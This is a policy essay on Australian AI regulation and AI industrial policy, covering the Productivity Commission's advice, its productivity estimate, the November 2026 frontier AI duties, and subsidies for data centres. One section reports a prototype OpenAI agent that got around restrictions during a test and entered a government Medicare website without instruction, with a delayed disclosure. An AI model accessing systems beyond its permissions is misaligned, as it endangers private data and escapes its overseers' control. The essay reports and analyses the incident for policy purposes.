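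*Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig and Fike, 2016) is more encouraging. It compares expert scores for more than a hundred major rules with how agencies prepared each rule. The results suggest that the analysis would improve if the White House office had more resources and a larger role, or if agencies asked for public comments before drafting the rule, which is closer to the Productivity Commission's method. These are correlations, and agencies may consult more on rules they already plan to analyse carefully.

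Better analysis does not necessarily lead to better rules. In *The Triumph of Regulatory Politics*, Shapiro and Morrall (2012) looked at 109 major American rules issued between 2000 and 2009 and found little correlation between how much information an analysis contained and the net benefits of the rule. Politics seemed to matter more, since the rules with the highest net benefits had attracted few public comments and did not come at the end of a president's term. But the net benefits were mostly the agencies' own estimates and left out anything without a price, so a rule that prevented a rare catastrophe could look worthless in this data.

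Hahn and Tetlock reviewed the wider evidence in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008). They found some cases where analysis had made a difference, but no strong evidence of a large effect overall.

None of these studies compares a formal gate with public advice, so any answer is tentative. A gate seems better at getting departments to do missing work. European Commission staff drafting the AI Act had to explain their options after the Board's first opinion, whereas a department can leave a Productivity Commission report unanswered. Nobody has shown that a gate leads to better final decisions, and governments can exempt the proposals that most need checking. The advantage of public advice is that the adviser can look at a whole policy, including options the department never considered.

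A gate may be worth its cost even if it rarely changes much, because analysis is cheap compared with the rules it covers. If an analysis costs €1 million and the rule costs €1 billion, making the rule 0.1 per cent cheaper covers the cost of the analysis.

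## The Commission's advice on AI regulation and what followed

Between October 2024 and December 2025, the Productivity Commission advised the Australian government three times against a general law on AI. The government dropped its plan for one. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the government announced binding duties for frontier AI developers and a regulator to enforce them.

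| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The government proposes mandatory guardrails |
| October 2024 | The Commission's submission opposes a single AI Act |
| August 2025 | The Commission's interim report asks for a pause on the guardrails |
| December 2025 | The National AI Plan relies on existing law, and the Commission's final report welcomes it |
| 18 June 2026 | An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare statistics website |
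| 15 July 2026 | The Prime Minister promises AI standards and sets up an Office of AI |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI tells the government about the June incident |
| 10 November 2026 | The Prime Minister announces frontier AI duties and a regulator |

### Existing law first

The Commission had already published three research papers on AI when the industry department proposed the guardrails. They would have turned ten voluntary duties, such as testing models and planning for risks, into law for AI in high-risk settings. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), a submission to the department, set out the steps it wanted officials to follow instead:

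1. Find out whether existing laws already deal with the risk.
2. If they don't, clarify or amend them, and give regulators the money and training to enforce them.
3. If a gap remains, consider a new law, preferably a technology-neutral one (aimed at a harm whatever tool causes it), and pass it only if the benefits exceed the costs.

The final report keeps this order and puts laws written specifically for AI at the very end.

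The submission recommends that officials compare an AI system with what people would do without it. For example, they should compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, not with a world free of crashes. This is sensible, but it is less reassuring for frontier AI. Human drivers already kill people, whereas the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system exists only if someone builds one.

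The Productivity Commission thought it better to "wait and see how the technology develops" for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, and to address real risks as they emerged. It expected rules based on predicted uses to be too broad. It also wanted Australia to follow international rules where possible, since the country imports much of its AI and local rules would add to companies' costs.

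By December 2025 there was no single international approach to follow. The Productivity Commission found that, across the 38 OECD countries, places with no AI-specific law in force produced 49 per cent of combined GDP, places with broad laws (mainly the EU) 35 per cent, and places with narrow laws 16 per cent. These shares are a poor guide to who regulates frontier AI, because only a few companies build it. California is in the narrow group, but its law deals with catastrophic risks and several of the leading developers are based there, so a country that wanted to copy existing frontier rules could have started with California's.

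The department had offered three ways to make the guardrails law: amending existing laws one field at a time, passing a framework law with shared definitions, or passing a single AI Act. In 2024 the Productivity Commission rejected only the single Act. It expected courts to struggle to apply one set of definitions to fields as different as health care and competition, and it was willing to consider the framework law. The final report gives this distinction less weight. It treats the guardrails as economy-wide regulation, although only one of the department's options was a single AI Act.

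The interim report of August 2025 recommended pausing the guardrails until departments had finished their gap analyses (reviews of which AI harms existing laws cover). The final report dropped that recommendation because the government had already moved away from the guardrails. The final report also changed the test for AI-specific law. The draft, which the Gradient Institute reprinted in its reply, allowed such a law only where a technology-neutral one was not feasible. The final version also allows it where a technology-neutral law "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". The duties announced in November 2026 would meet this broader test more easily.

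The Productivity Commission recommended the medicines regulator's review of its own legislation as a model gap analysis. The regulator found the law largely suitable for AI but suggested that terms such as "manufacturer" might need amending. The final report describes four kinds of gap that other reviews might find.

| Gap | Preferred response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a harm, or makes a rare one common | A technology-neutral law | Sharing fake sexual images without consent |
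| A law may not apply to AI | Clarify the law | Who counts as the manufacturer of an AI product |
| A law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | More enforcement or higher penalties | Fraud |
| AI makes it harder to show who is liable | Depends on the law concerned | Whether an AI model can be a person's legal "agent" |

Parliament outlawed the sharing of fake sexual images in 2024, after AI had made them easy to make and they had spread online. Waiting for this kind of harm before legislating is hard on the first victims, but society can still fix its laws afterwards, which it might not be able to do after a catastrophe.

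The Commission accepts that some products need rules of their own. Australia requires new car models to meet design rules before anyone can import them, because general laws would not deal well enough with design defects. A frontier model trained overseas and used by millions of Australians looks rather similar, but the Commission doesn't make that comparison in its final report.

### The case against mandatory guardrails

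The Productivity Commission thought the ten guardrails worked well as voluntary guidelines, especially for small businesses with no formal way of managing risk. It had three objections to making them law.

One objection was that the guardrails would duplicate existing laws, because they would have applied to every high-risk use of AI, even those already regulated. Makers of medical devices, for example, already had to meet similar requirements. This objection is strong for hospitals and banks, which have their own regulators, but weaker for the companies that train frontier models, since the final report doesn't name an existing Australian regulator responsible for checking those models before release.

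The Commission also objected that the proposal might treat all general-purpose models above some technical threshold as high-risk, without saying what the threshold was. It warned that this could cover common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Commission was right to complain about the missing threshold. But a tool can be both common and dangerous, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots also build some of the most capable models.

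The last objection was that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, rather than outcomes, and so did not directly prevent harm. The Commission prefers laws that punish the harm itself. Such laws work when the offender can pay for the harm and the courts can work out who caused it. But a company that caused a catastrophe could not compensate everyone, and a fine would come only after the harm was done, so a government can regulate little except the process for that kind of risk.

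### Copyright

Under Australian law, AI developers need a licence to copy protected works for training. The Productivity Commission recommended changing copyright law in 2016, and in its interim report it asked about an exception for text and data mining. After receiving hundreds of submissions, it decided that any change would be premature.

The Commission found that licensing was developing for valuable collections such as news archives and books, but was harder for the open web because a developer cannot practically negotiate with the owners of hundreds of millions of websites. Nobody knew whether a market for that material would appear, how overseas courts would rule on copying for AI, or how much AI would reduce creators' incomes. It therefore advised the government to monitor all three for three years, and then consider an independent review if the problems remained.

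This position was more cautious than the interim report's question had led many artists to expect. It was also the clearest plan for waiting in the Commission's AI advice, because the Commission specified what to watch, for how long and what to do next.

### How the Commission reached $116 billion

The final report's best-known figure is that AI could add $116 billion to Australia's GDP over a decade (all sums here are in Australian dollars). It is based on an estimate of multifactor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

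The Productivity Commission began with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which it considered too pessimistic, and changed two of its assumptions. The method multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the gain in the affected part.

| Step | Acemoglu | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
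| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of software that interprets images, at 2022 computing prices and with each firm building its own system. The Commission assumed that firms would build half of their AI systems and buy the other half ready-made. It estimated that AI would pay for itself in 50 per cent of tasks if firms built the systems and 90 per cent if they bought them, and took the average.

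The other change is in the assumption about whether AI saves only labour or capital too. Both estimates start from studies suggesting that AI reduces the labour needed for a task by about 21.5 per cent. If it saves only labour, which receives 53 per cent of national income, the productivity gain is 11.4 per cent. If AI also lets a programmer get more out of a laptop and an office, the gain is the full 21.5 per cent. The Commission assumed an equal mix of the two cases.

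Dividing 2.3 per cent by labour's share of income gives a rise in labour productivity of about 4.3 per cent:

0.023 / 0.53 ≈ 0.043

With GDP at $2.67 trillion, that gain comes to about $116 billion, or $4,400 a person. This is the extra output in a single year once the whole gain has arrived, though some readers have taken the phrase "over the next decade" to mean a ten-year total. If the gain built up evenly over ten years, the total would be more than $600 billion.

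The two equal splits are assumptions, and the first one affects the estimate considerably. The same method would give about $83 billion if AI paid for itself in only 50 per cent of suitable tasks, and about $149 billion if it did so in 90 per cent.

Other studies' estimates of the ten-year gain in multifactor productivity range from 0.5 to 13 per cent. The highest figure comes from comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions. The Commission considers a gain above 2.3 per cent likely but stresses the uncertainty. It notes that most of the evidence on individual tasks comes from earlier AI models, which is a reason to think the 2.3 per cent figure is now too low.

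A larger problem is that people use the $116 billion figure to measure what Australia would lose by regulating AI, when it estimates what AI might be worth to the country. The Productivity Commission says in appendix B that it could not directly estimate the effect of its AI reforms. A rule that reduced the $116 billion by 1 per cent would cost Australia about $1.2 billion a year, and one that reduced it by 10 per cent would cost $11.6 billion. The final report gives no way to tell which amount is closer to the cost of the guardrails.

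The Commission's main evidence that regulation discourages innovation comes from the EU's 2018 data protection law, the GDPR. Studies found that investment in European technology start-ups fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. But the GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, while a duty on frontier developers would apply to only a handful of firms.

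### The other side of the sum

Neither chapter 1 of the final report, which covers AI regulation, nor the AI modelling in appendix B estimates how much harm any AI rule would prevent. The government therefore had a dollar figure for AI's potential gains but not for its potential losses.

The Productivity Commission repeats the categories of danger in the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts. They include biological and chemical attacks and loss of control. The chapter doesn't return to loss of control after this list. The Commission then argues that few of AI's risks are wholly new, giving the examples of energy use, copyright, fake images, the manipulation of public opinion and consultation with workers.

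The Commission's claim that few AI risks are new allows for exceptions, and it is fair for the examples given. But how much AI adds to a risk matters more than whether the risk is new, as the Commission itself says when it tells regulators to focus on the additional risk. People could attempt biological attacks long before AI, but if a model made a successful attack ten times more likely, that increase would still be serious.

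The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, tried to quantify the harm from AI and automated systems. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) report that Australians lost $2.7 billion to scams in 2023 and more than $2 billion in 2024. Losses rose by over 25 per cent in early 2025, which some attributed to AI, and they suggest that AI might add about $500 million a year. They also cite Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, which the government expected to save $1.7 billion but which led to payouts of $2.4 billion.

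These figures show that it is possible to put a dollar value on some harms, but they barely weaken the Commission's case. Robodebt used a crude formula, not AI, as Davis and colleagues acknowledge, and $500 million is less than half of 1 per cent of $116 billion. Everyday harms of this size would justify better enforcement and perhaps some new rules. Only a much larger loss could change the overall balance of AI's benefits and harms, and the Institute didn't try to estimate one.

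### The critics and the Commission's replies

The Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches AI safety, objected to the whole method. In the Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), it proposes replacing the word "AI" in the Commission's draft recommendations with some well-understood new technology, such as a form of transport. The recommendations would still make sense. For Gradient this means that they depend on nothing particular to AI, and it gives three reasons why the most advanced AI needs different treatment:

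- Its abilities may improve very quickly and in directions nobody expects, perhaps faster than departments can finish a gap analysis.
- People use it for so many purposes that a review of known uses will miss some of the important ones.
- Even its developers understand little about how it works inside, so regulators can hardly be confident in their own assessments.

Gradient wanted a national body to study advanced AI so that the government would know enough to act quickly when it had to. It did not conclude that Australia should rush into broad mandatory rules. This position is close to the Commission's caution about regulating in ignorance, but Gradient saw the lack of knowledge as an urgent problem.

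Davis and colleagues wanted legislation sooner than the Commission did. They agreed that technology-neutral law should be the default and that gap analyses were useful. But they thought a review of all Australian law would take too long, and proposed a quick one covering only the most serious harms. At the same time, the government would prepare a framework law with common definitions, a method for assessing risk and a duty on developers to take reasonable steps. They warned that otherwise governments would end up making the rules during emergencies, when they legislate badly.

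They also asked the Commission to compare the costs and benefits of relying mainly on existing law, passing a detailed AI Act, and adopting their own framework. This was a natural request to make of a productivity review body. The final report argues against a detailed AI Act but doesn't include the comparison.

The Institute also doubted the productivity forecast. It cited a study of 25,000 workers in Denmark, which found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. This is useful evidence against rapid upheaval in the job market, but weaker evidence against the Commission's estimate. Workers can produce more in the same hours for the same pay, at least for a while, with the benefit going to employers or customers.

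Other critics were worried mainly about speed. The Productivity Commission lists Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with the long-term future, and Global Shield Australia, which campaigns on global catastrophes, among those who opposed delaying dedicated AI law. Many of these opponents argued that AI was developing too fast to wait. Good Ancestors had also raised concerns about terrorists using AI and regulators falling behind. Business groups, however, generally wanted no mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete.

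The Commission replied that gap analyses were themselves an urgent form of protection, because they would help regulators apply existing laws. It argued that a government that wrote the guardrails first could not know how they would fit with those laws, and it rejected the Institute's idea of doing both at once for the same reason. This is a good argument against finalising a law too early, but a less convincing one against starting to draft it.

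On certainty, it replied that any new AI law would leave businesses unsure of their position until courts had interpreted it. Davis and colleagues made the opposite argument, that firms hold back when they don't know what rules are coming. Evidence from businesses supports both. MYOB, an accounting software company, told the Commission that it wanted to know what was happening with the guardrails. Montu, a health company, feared excessive regulation but said that having no clear rules also created risks. Above all, these companies seem to have wanted a decision that would last.

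The Commission also rejected the idea that the guardrails would settle who is liable when AI causes harm. It thought the best answer would vary from one law to another, which seems right.

None of these replies directly addresses Gradient's main point. The final report mentions that some participants worried about how poorly people understand AI, but it recommends the same steps for a frontier model as for an avocado-sorting robot.

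### The government changes course

The government published its National AI Plan shortly before the Commission finished its final report. The plan relied on Australia's existing, largely technology-neutral laws and moved away from the guardrails. Ministers had received the interim report about four months earlier, so the Commission may have influenced them, but much of the business world wanted the same approach. The final report welcomed the decision but came too late to affect it.

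The government set up a new body, the Australian AI Safety Institute. Ayres and Charlton said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The Commission expected the institute to help departments with their gap analyses. The institute is also the closest thing to the national body that Gradient had asked for.

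The plan to manage without new AI laws lasted about seven months. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national standards for AI, backed by legislation. *AI in Australia's interests*, a release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, presents the standards as a way to capture the opportunity, share the benefits and keep Australians safe. A new office opened in the Prime Minister's department the same day to design the standards and turn them into law, according to the department's *Office of AI* page. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a significant change of policy and reported that Parliament should receive the legislation in early 2027.

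The July standards mainly concerned data centres and copyright, and Albanese justified them partly as a way to avoid depending on foreign monopolies. The government still relied largely on existing efforts for frontier safety. In a separate release that month, ministers Ayres, Leigh and Charlton listed AI safety priorities that built on those efforts.

On copyright, though, Albanese did not follow the Commission's advice to monitor the problem for three years. He promised that no company would be able to use Australian creative works to train AI without the creator's consent, according to the law firm Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*. For training inside Australia, this largely restates existing law. The Productivity Commission had explained that most training happens overseas, where Australian copyright law doesn't apply. Unless the new law can be applied to companies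 that train overseas, creators may gain less than the promise suggests.

### The Medicare incident

The government didn't know in July that an AI agent had already entered one of its websites. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June while researching health statistics. White describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

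*Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent was on a test run that involved researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached patients' personal details. *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the model as a prototype that got around restrictions to enter a section holding private files.

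OpenAI told the department on 10 September, 84 days later, by emailing a general address that staff checked once a day. Albanese made the incident public later that month while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and text messages to report that the government had also been responsible for delays.

The known damage was small, but the incident fits the Commission's fourth kind of gap almost exactly. Breaking into a government computer was already a crime, but criminal law usually depends on what a person intended, and nobody appears to have told the agent to break in. The Commission's list of gap analyses that departments had completed by December 2025 covered health care, medicines and medical devices, and consumer law. None was about AI agents and computer crime.

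The government commissioned a rapid review in September. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* considers what AI companies should have to report, how criminal law applies, what other countries do and how agencies should respond to the next incident. This work is similar to a gap analysis, and officials did it in about two months. The review was not independent, since the Prime Minister's department conducted it and it partly covered the government's own performance.

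### The November announcement

On 10 November the government released the review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes two of them. One is that the government should consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (an AI system doing things its developers didn't intend). The other is that it should consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

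Albanese went further the same day by announcing a law for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They would have to let independent experts evaluate their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and report incidents to the government quickly. A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would have to assess risks and keep publishing information about their safety and security frameworks. The parliamentary committee on AI, which finished its work the same month, also recommended a safety regulator.

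Albanese called Australia a "first mover", although the EU and California already had laws for frontier developers. The new duties are specific to AI and regulate processes such as testing and reporting, features the Commission had disliked in the guardrails. But they apply only to frontier companies, so a hospital or bank that buys an AI system would not face the duplicate paperwork that worried the Commission most.

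### Did the advice fail?

The critics have a good case, at least for frontier models. The Commission recommended waiting for real risks to emerge. Davis and colleagues warned that an emergency would then set the rules, and fourteen months later the government announced a new law in response to one. Two months is not a reckless pace, and Parliament still has to consider the details. Even so, officials could have started on the same questions in 2025 without the pressure of an incident.

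It is less clear that the guardrails would have prevented the incident. They required companies to test their models, and this agent got into the website during a test. The guardrails might have encouraged OpenAI to restrict the agent more tightly, if they had applied to a prototype.

The risk of an AI agent acting on its own initiative was known before the Medicare incident. The Commission had named loss of control as a risk in its final report, and Gradient had warned that advanced AI could behave in ways that a review of known uses would miss. The Commission's defenders could reply that in December 2025 Australia had no public case of an AI agent breaking into a government system on its own initiative, and that advisers have to work with the evidence they have. The Medicare incident made the risk harder for ministers to ignore.

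The government heard about the breach only in September, so new evidence also can't explain the July announcement. Albanese had already decided to legislate on copyright and data centres for other reasons. Nothing had made the Commission's copyright advice wrong by July, but the Prime Minister preferred a different policy, as he was entitled to.

On a more favourable reading, the government followed roughly the order the Commission recommended. Officials reviewed the existing arrangements, found them inadequate and proposed a law narrower than the guardrails. On this view, waiting produced a better-targeted law, though it also led to one minor breach.

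That reading depends on luck, since the first serious warning happened to be small and the government learned of it only because OpenAI eventually sent an email. Waiting to see which risks emerge makes sense only if somebody will see them. The Commission named things to watch and set a time limit for copyright, but it did neither for frontier AI, and it did not recommend that developers report dangerous behaviour. A reporting duty would have imposed little burden and suited the Commission's approach, so leaving it out looks like the clearest mistake in the advice.

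The November law may have a similar gap. It covers companies that operate in Australia, as OpenAI does. A developer with no business there could test an agent overseas and cause the same kind of breach, and the new regulator would have little power over that developer.

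## Testing AI industrial policy

Judging AI subsidies is closer to the Productivity Commission's usual work than judging AI safety rules is. In its latest Trade and Assistance Review, the Commission estimates that federal budget support for industry rose by 6.4 per cent to $16.8 billion in 2024–25 (sums are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise). That is about the usual share of GDP, but more of the money now goes to industries the government has chosen. More than half of the rise, nearly $570 million, came from programs linked to Future Made in Australia, the government's main industrial policy, which so far mostly supports clean energy.

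AI may be next. In the July 2026 release on AI standards by Albanese and colleagues, Industry Minister Tim Ayres said Future Made in Australia meant "securing critical AI investments here".

A reviewer would want to know what market failure such an investment fixes, how much of the activity would happen anyway and who receives the gains. They would also ask what else the money, power and water could be used for and how the support ends, two questions that ministers tend to skip.

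### What is the money for?

A market failure occurs when companies looking after their own interests invest too little, or too much, from society's point of view. High demand for computing power isn't one, since customers already pay data centres for it. Nor is job creation, if the electricians who would build the centre already have work. A better reason for government support is spillovers, which are benefits that a company creates for others and can't charge for, as when an engineer learns to train models at one firm and leaves to start another. J.L. Sheaffer's 1984 dissent on computers relied on a similar idea. The spillover argument supports funding a research lab more than a hall of servers that a few technicians look after.

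Future Made in Australia has its own test, the National Interest Framework. The Productivity Commission's *Future Made in Australia legislation* (2024), a submission to a Senate committee, describes two ways for an industry to qualify. An industry can qualify if it would help cut emissions and Australia could keep a lasting advantage in it. It can also qualify on security grounds if Australia needs some domestic production, a loss of supply would do unacceptable harm, private companies are unwilling to invest without public money, and the spending offers "compelling public value".

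AI data centres would probably have to qualify on security grounds. They would struggle to show that private companies are unwilling to invest.

### Would the company have come anyway?

Additionality is the share of a subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. In an invented example, a government gives $100 million to a foreign-owned data centre. The grant costs the country $125 million, because taxes discourage some work and investment, and the example assumes that this wastes 25 cents for every dollar raised. The centre would bring local benefits worth $250 million. The grant can take credit only for the part that depended on it:

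net benefit = additionality × $250 million − $125 million

| Additionality | Benefit due to the grant | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $75 million | $125 million | −$50 million |
| 50% | $125 million | $125 million | 0 |
| 70% | $175 million | $125 million | $50 million |

For a single data centre, 30 per cent means a 30 per cent chance that the grant determined where the company built it. The company knows the true probability better than the government does, and has a strong incentive to say that it would build in Singapore without the grant.

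A reviewer can test a company's claim that it would not have invested without a subsidy. If the company had already bought land or applied for a grid connection before it asked for money, it was probably going to invest anyway. Its unsubsidised projects in other countries show what it will build at its own expense. For a program with many applicants, such as grants to AI start-ups, a reviewer can compare the firms that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, but this method doesn't work for a single billion-dollar deal.

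The evidence on Australian data centres suggests low additionality. According to the United States Studies Centre, Australia ranked second in the world as a destination for data-centre investment in 2024, and it already has more than 250 facilities. MacroBusiness' *Data centres will drive up energy, water and construction costs* (2026) reports a Commonwealth Bank estimate of about 6 gigawatts of potential capacity in the pipeline. The bank based this on public announcements, and companies announce more than they build. Still, a general subsidy would mostly pay for investment that was going to happen anyway.

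Centres for training frontier models might be different, because most training happens overseas. But the reason may be copyright law rather than cost. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* calls copyright law a barrier to AI companies doing research and building at scale in Australia. If that is right, a grant would compensate companies for an obstacle that the government has chosen to keep.

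### Who receives the gains?

The country's loss depends on who owns the centre. If the foreign-owned centre would have come anyway, its shareholders keep the $100 million and the country is $125 million worse off. If Australians owned it, the $100 million would stay in the country and the loss would be $25 million, though taxpayers who own no shares in the company might not benefit.

Governments can keep some of the gains by buying shares instead of giving grants, but they also share the losses. They can also lend at below-market rates, which makes the subsidy harder to see. If a bank would charge a risky company 8 per cent and the government charges 3 per cent, a $100 million loan contains a subsidy of about $5 million a year, even if the company repays it in full. The Productivity Commission (2023) worked out a way to estimate this cost, but said the estimates would improve if all government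 lenders published their loans' credit ratings and discounts.

### PsiQuantum

PsiQuantum is a Californian company trying to build a large quantum computer. Although it doesn't develop AI, its deal with two Australian governments shows how officials handle a foreign technology company asking for a lot of money.

PsiQuantum made an unsolicited proposal in November 2022. In April 2024 the federal and Queensland governments announced about $940 million for the company in shares, loans and grants. Officials had tested the market by approaching 21 other quantum firms, but confidentially and while already negotiating with PsiQuantum, according to Startup Daily's *Audit of the federal government's $466 million PsiQuantum deal declares it 'appropriate'* (2025). They also had to finish the test in time to advise ministers in October 2023.

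Consultants who audited the deal for the industry department found the process appropriate, although officials had not defined in any detail the ratings they gave the other firms. The consultants also found that the department was suitably cautious at first, and that its advice focused more on the benefits as the project went on, while still acknowledging the risks. Such a shift can happen without any dishonesty, but people who spend eighteen months on a deal tend to want it to succeed, which is a good reason to have someone independent check the figures.

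The department hired technical, legal and commercial advisers, and consultants later audited the deal, but all of them worked for the department. The opposition's science spokesman, Paul Fletcher, asked the Australian National Audit Office to investigate, but no investigation went ahead. iTnews' *PsiQuantum transparency bid draws an eleventh-hour blank* reports that a new Queensland government put the investment under review.

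In a January 2024 brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) listed what Australia would get: an Asia-Pacific headquarters in Brisbane, a flagship site with an expected life of 20 years, work with local universities and manufacturers, and "hundreds of new high-skilled jobs". If that means 500 jobs, the governments committed almost $1.9 million for each one. This comparison is a little harsh because PsiQuantum may repay the loans and the shares could become valuable, but the jobs alone still can't justify the deal.

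PsiQuantum has since found other backers. *U.S. Department of War Announces $350 Million Quantum Package* (Abdel-Kareem, 2026) reports a conditional American government loan of up to US$150 million for its factory in California, a month after a US$100 million award under the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that subsidises chip-making. The chip designer AMD also plans to invest (Popa, 2026, *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum*). Australia's early money may have helped to attract these backers, but a company with this much support would probably have built its computer somewhere, so Australia mainly bought the location. A reviewer should therefore count only the value of having the computer in Brisbane, which is much less than the value of the computer itself.

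The target for starting the computer was 2027, so it will soon be possible to check at least one of the promises.

### What else could the power and water do?

In March 2026, Australia mainly offered data centres faster decisions rather than cash. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) promised priority in federal assessments to the projects that best matched five expectations. Developers are expected to serve the national interest, bring new clean power and pay their share of network costs, use water carefully, train Australian workers, and give local researchers and start-ups access to computing power on favourable terms. The expectations are not legally binding, as HWL Ebsworth's *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* explains.

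Giving one project priority costs the government little money, but it moves another project down the queue, which could be a hospital or a wind farm.

In September the government consulted on turning similar conditions into law. The rules would cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and large-scale AI training, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Operators would have to underwrite enough new renewable power to offset what they use, backed by batteries, pumped hydro or gas. They would also have to pay for grid connections and water infrastructure, and cut their consumption when the local grid was under stress. One heading in PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper from the Prime Minister's department, is "Impose no net costs on consumers and communities".

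This principle is sound and makes the reviewer's job easier. If a company pays the full cost of everything it uses, officials don't need to work out whether a data centre is the best use of the electricity, because the company will build only if the centre is worth more to it than that cost. Commissioner Stephen King also supports the principle, writing in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (2026) that the public should not bear the cost of new power and water infrastructure for data centres.

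It is hard to judge whether a power supply is "new". A company that signs a contract with a wind farm that would have been built anyway adds nothing to the supply and leaves everyone else with less power than before. A reviewer therefore has to estimate additionality for the wind farm as well as for the data centre.

The supply of workers is even harder to increase. A data-centre operator can pay for a wind farm but can't quickly produce more electricians, so it hires them away from other projects, including housing. In the invented example, suppose that $80 million of the $250 million in local benefits comes from work that the same people would otherwise have done elsewhere. The true benefit falls to $170 million, and the grant now needs additionality of about 74 per cent to break even.

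Conditions on investment also have costs. When the government expects a company to offer cheap computing power to start-ups, it is in effect taxing data centres to subsidise start-ups, but neither the tax nor the subsidy appears in the budget. The parliamentary committee on AI wants more such conditions. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that it recommended reserving computing capacity for domestic use. King warns against "nice-to-have conditions on investment" that would make the country fall behind. Each condition may be worth having, but a reviewer would ask how much the company would pay to avoid it, and whether the government could buy the same benefit more cheaply.

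Some improvements need no subsidy. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says that approvals differ by state, with New South Wales treating large data centres as projects of state significance and Victoria often sending them to a minister for assessment. A single set of national rules could save companies money and stop states from competing for investment by lowering their standards, a concern King raises.

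### How does the support end?

When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Future Made in Australia in April 2024, the Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, warned that the government could end up supporting infant industries that never grow up. Former heads of the Commission backed her, according to The Nightly's *Productivity Commission bosses line up behind chair Danielle Wood*. Capital Brief reported that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, eventually agreed that investments needed an "exit ramp".

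Agreeing on an exit is easier than writing one into law. By that July, the program's planned cost was $22.7 billion, according to MacroBusiness' *Albo's Future Made will destroy Australia's productivity future* (2024), which is as hostile as its title suggests. The Commission's Senate submission was friendlier. It welcomed the National Interest Framework but asked for six changes to the bill:

- Only industries that pass an assessment should get support. The bill required an assessment only if the minister asked for one.
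- Programs that ministers had already announced, such as those for solar panels and batteries, should face the same assessment.
- The government should publish the data and reasoning behind each assessment.
- Community benefits, such as local jobs, should be conditions of support rather than another way to qualify.
- An independent body should review each supported industry regularly.
- Support should have a time limit, and should stop early if a review finds that it isn't working.

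More than a year after Wood's warning, the Productivity Commission still wasn't convinced that the government had dealt with the risk of "forever subsidies", according to Capital Brief's *'We don't need to panic'*. The program's production tax incentives begin in 2027–28, and the Commission projects that they will provide more than $11 billion over the next decade and beyond.

Exits from support matter even more in AI because the hardware ages quickly. A data centre that needed help to buy its first chips may need help again when those chips are out of date. In the invented example, a second grant of $100 million to keep the centre open brings the total cost to $250 million, which equals the local benefit. The two grants then break even only if none of that benefit would have occurred without them. A government could avoid this by paying in instalments and stating in the contract what would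 end the payments.

Supporters of intervention reply that other countries subsidise their industries, so Australia has to as well. RenewEconomy's *Bizarre and naive* uses the Commission's own count of 1,800 trade-distorting measures worldwide in 2023 to argue for more Australian support. The count can also support the opposite conclusion, because foreign subsidies can make AI services cheaper for Australian businesses and consumers, as Commissioner Catherine de Fontenay explained with the release of the latest Trade and Assistance Review. A country that mostly buys AI can accept the discount. This argument is weaker for an Australian company that competes with the subsidised one, or if the foreign government later restricts exports.

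Europe's experience with computer chips is not encouraging. The EU set out to raise its share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, and the European Commission proposed its Chips Act in 2022 without an impact assessment, citing urgency. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach the target. The Commission's own forecast was 11.7 per cent. A market-share target is also of little use to a reviewer, because it doesn't show how many factories depended on the subsidies or whether Europeans gained from them.

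### The best case for intervention

Economists have become less hostile to industrial policy. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, review recent studies and find them more positive on the whole than older ones. They argue that much of the earlier work was only correlational. Governments often support industries that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison can make a subsidy look like the cause of an industry's decline.

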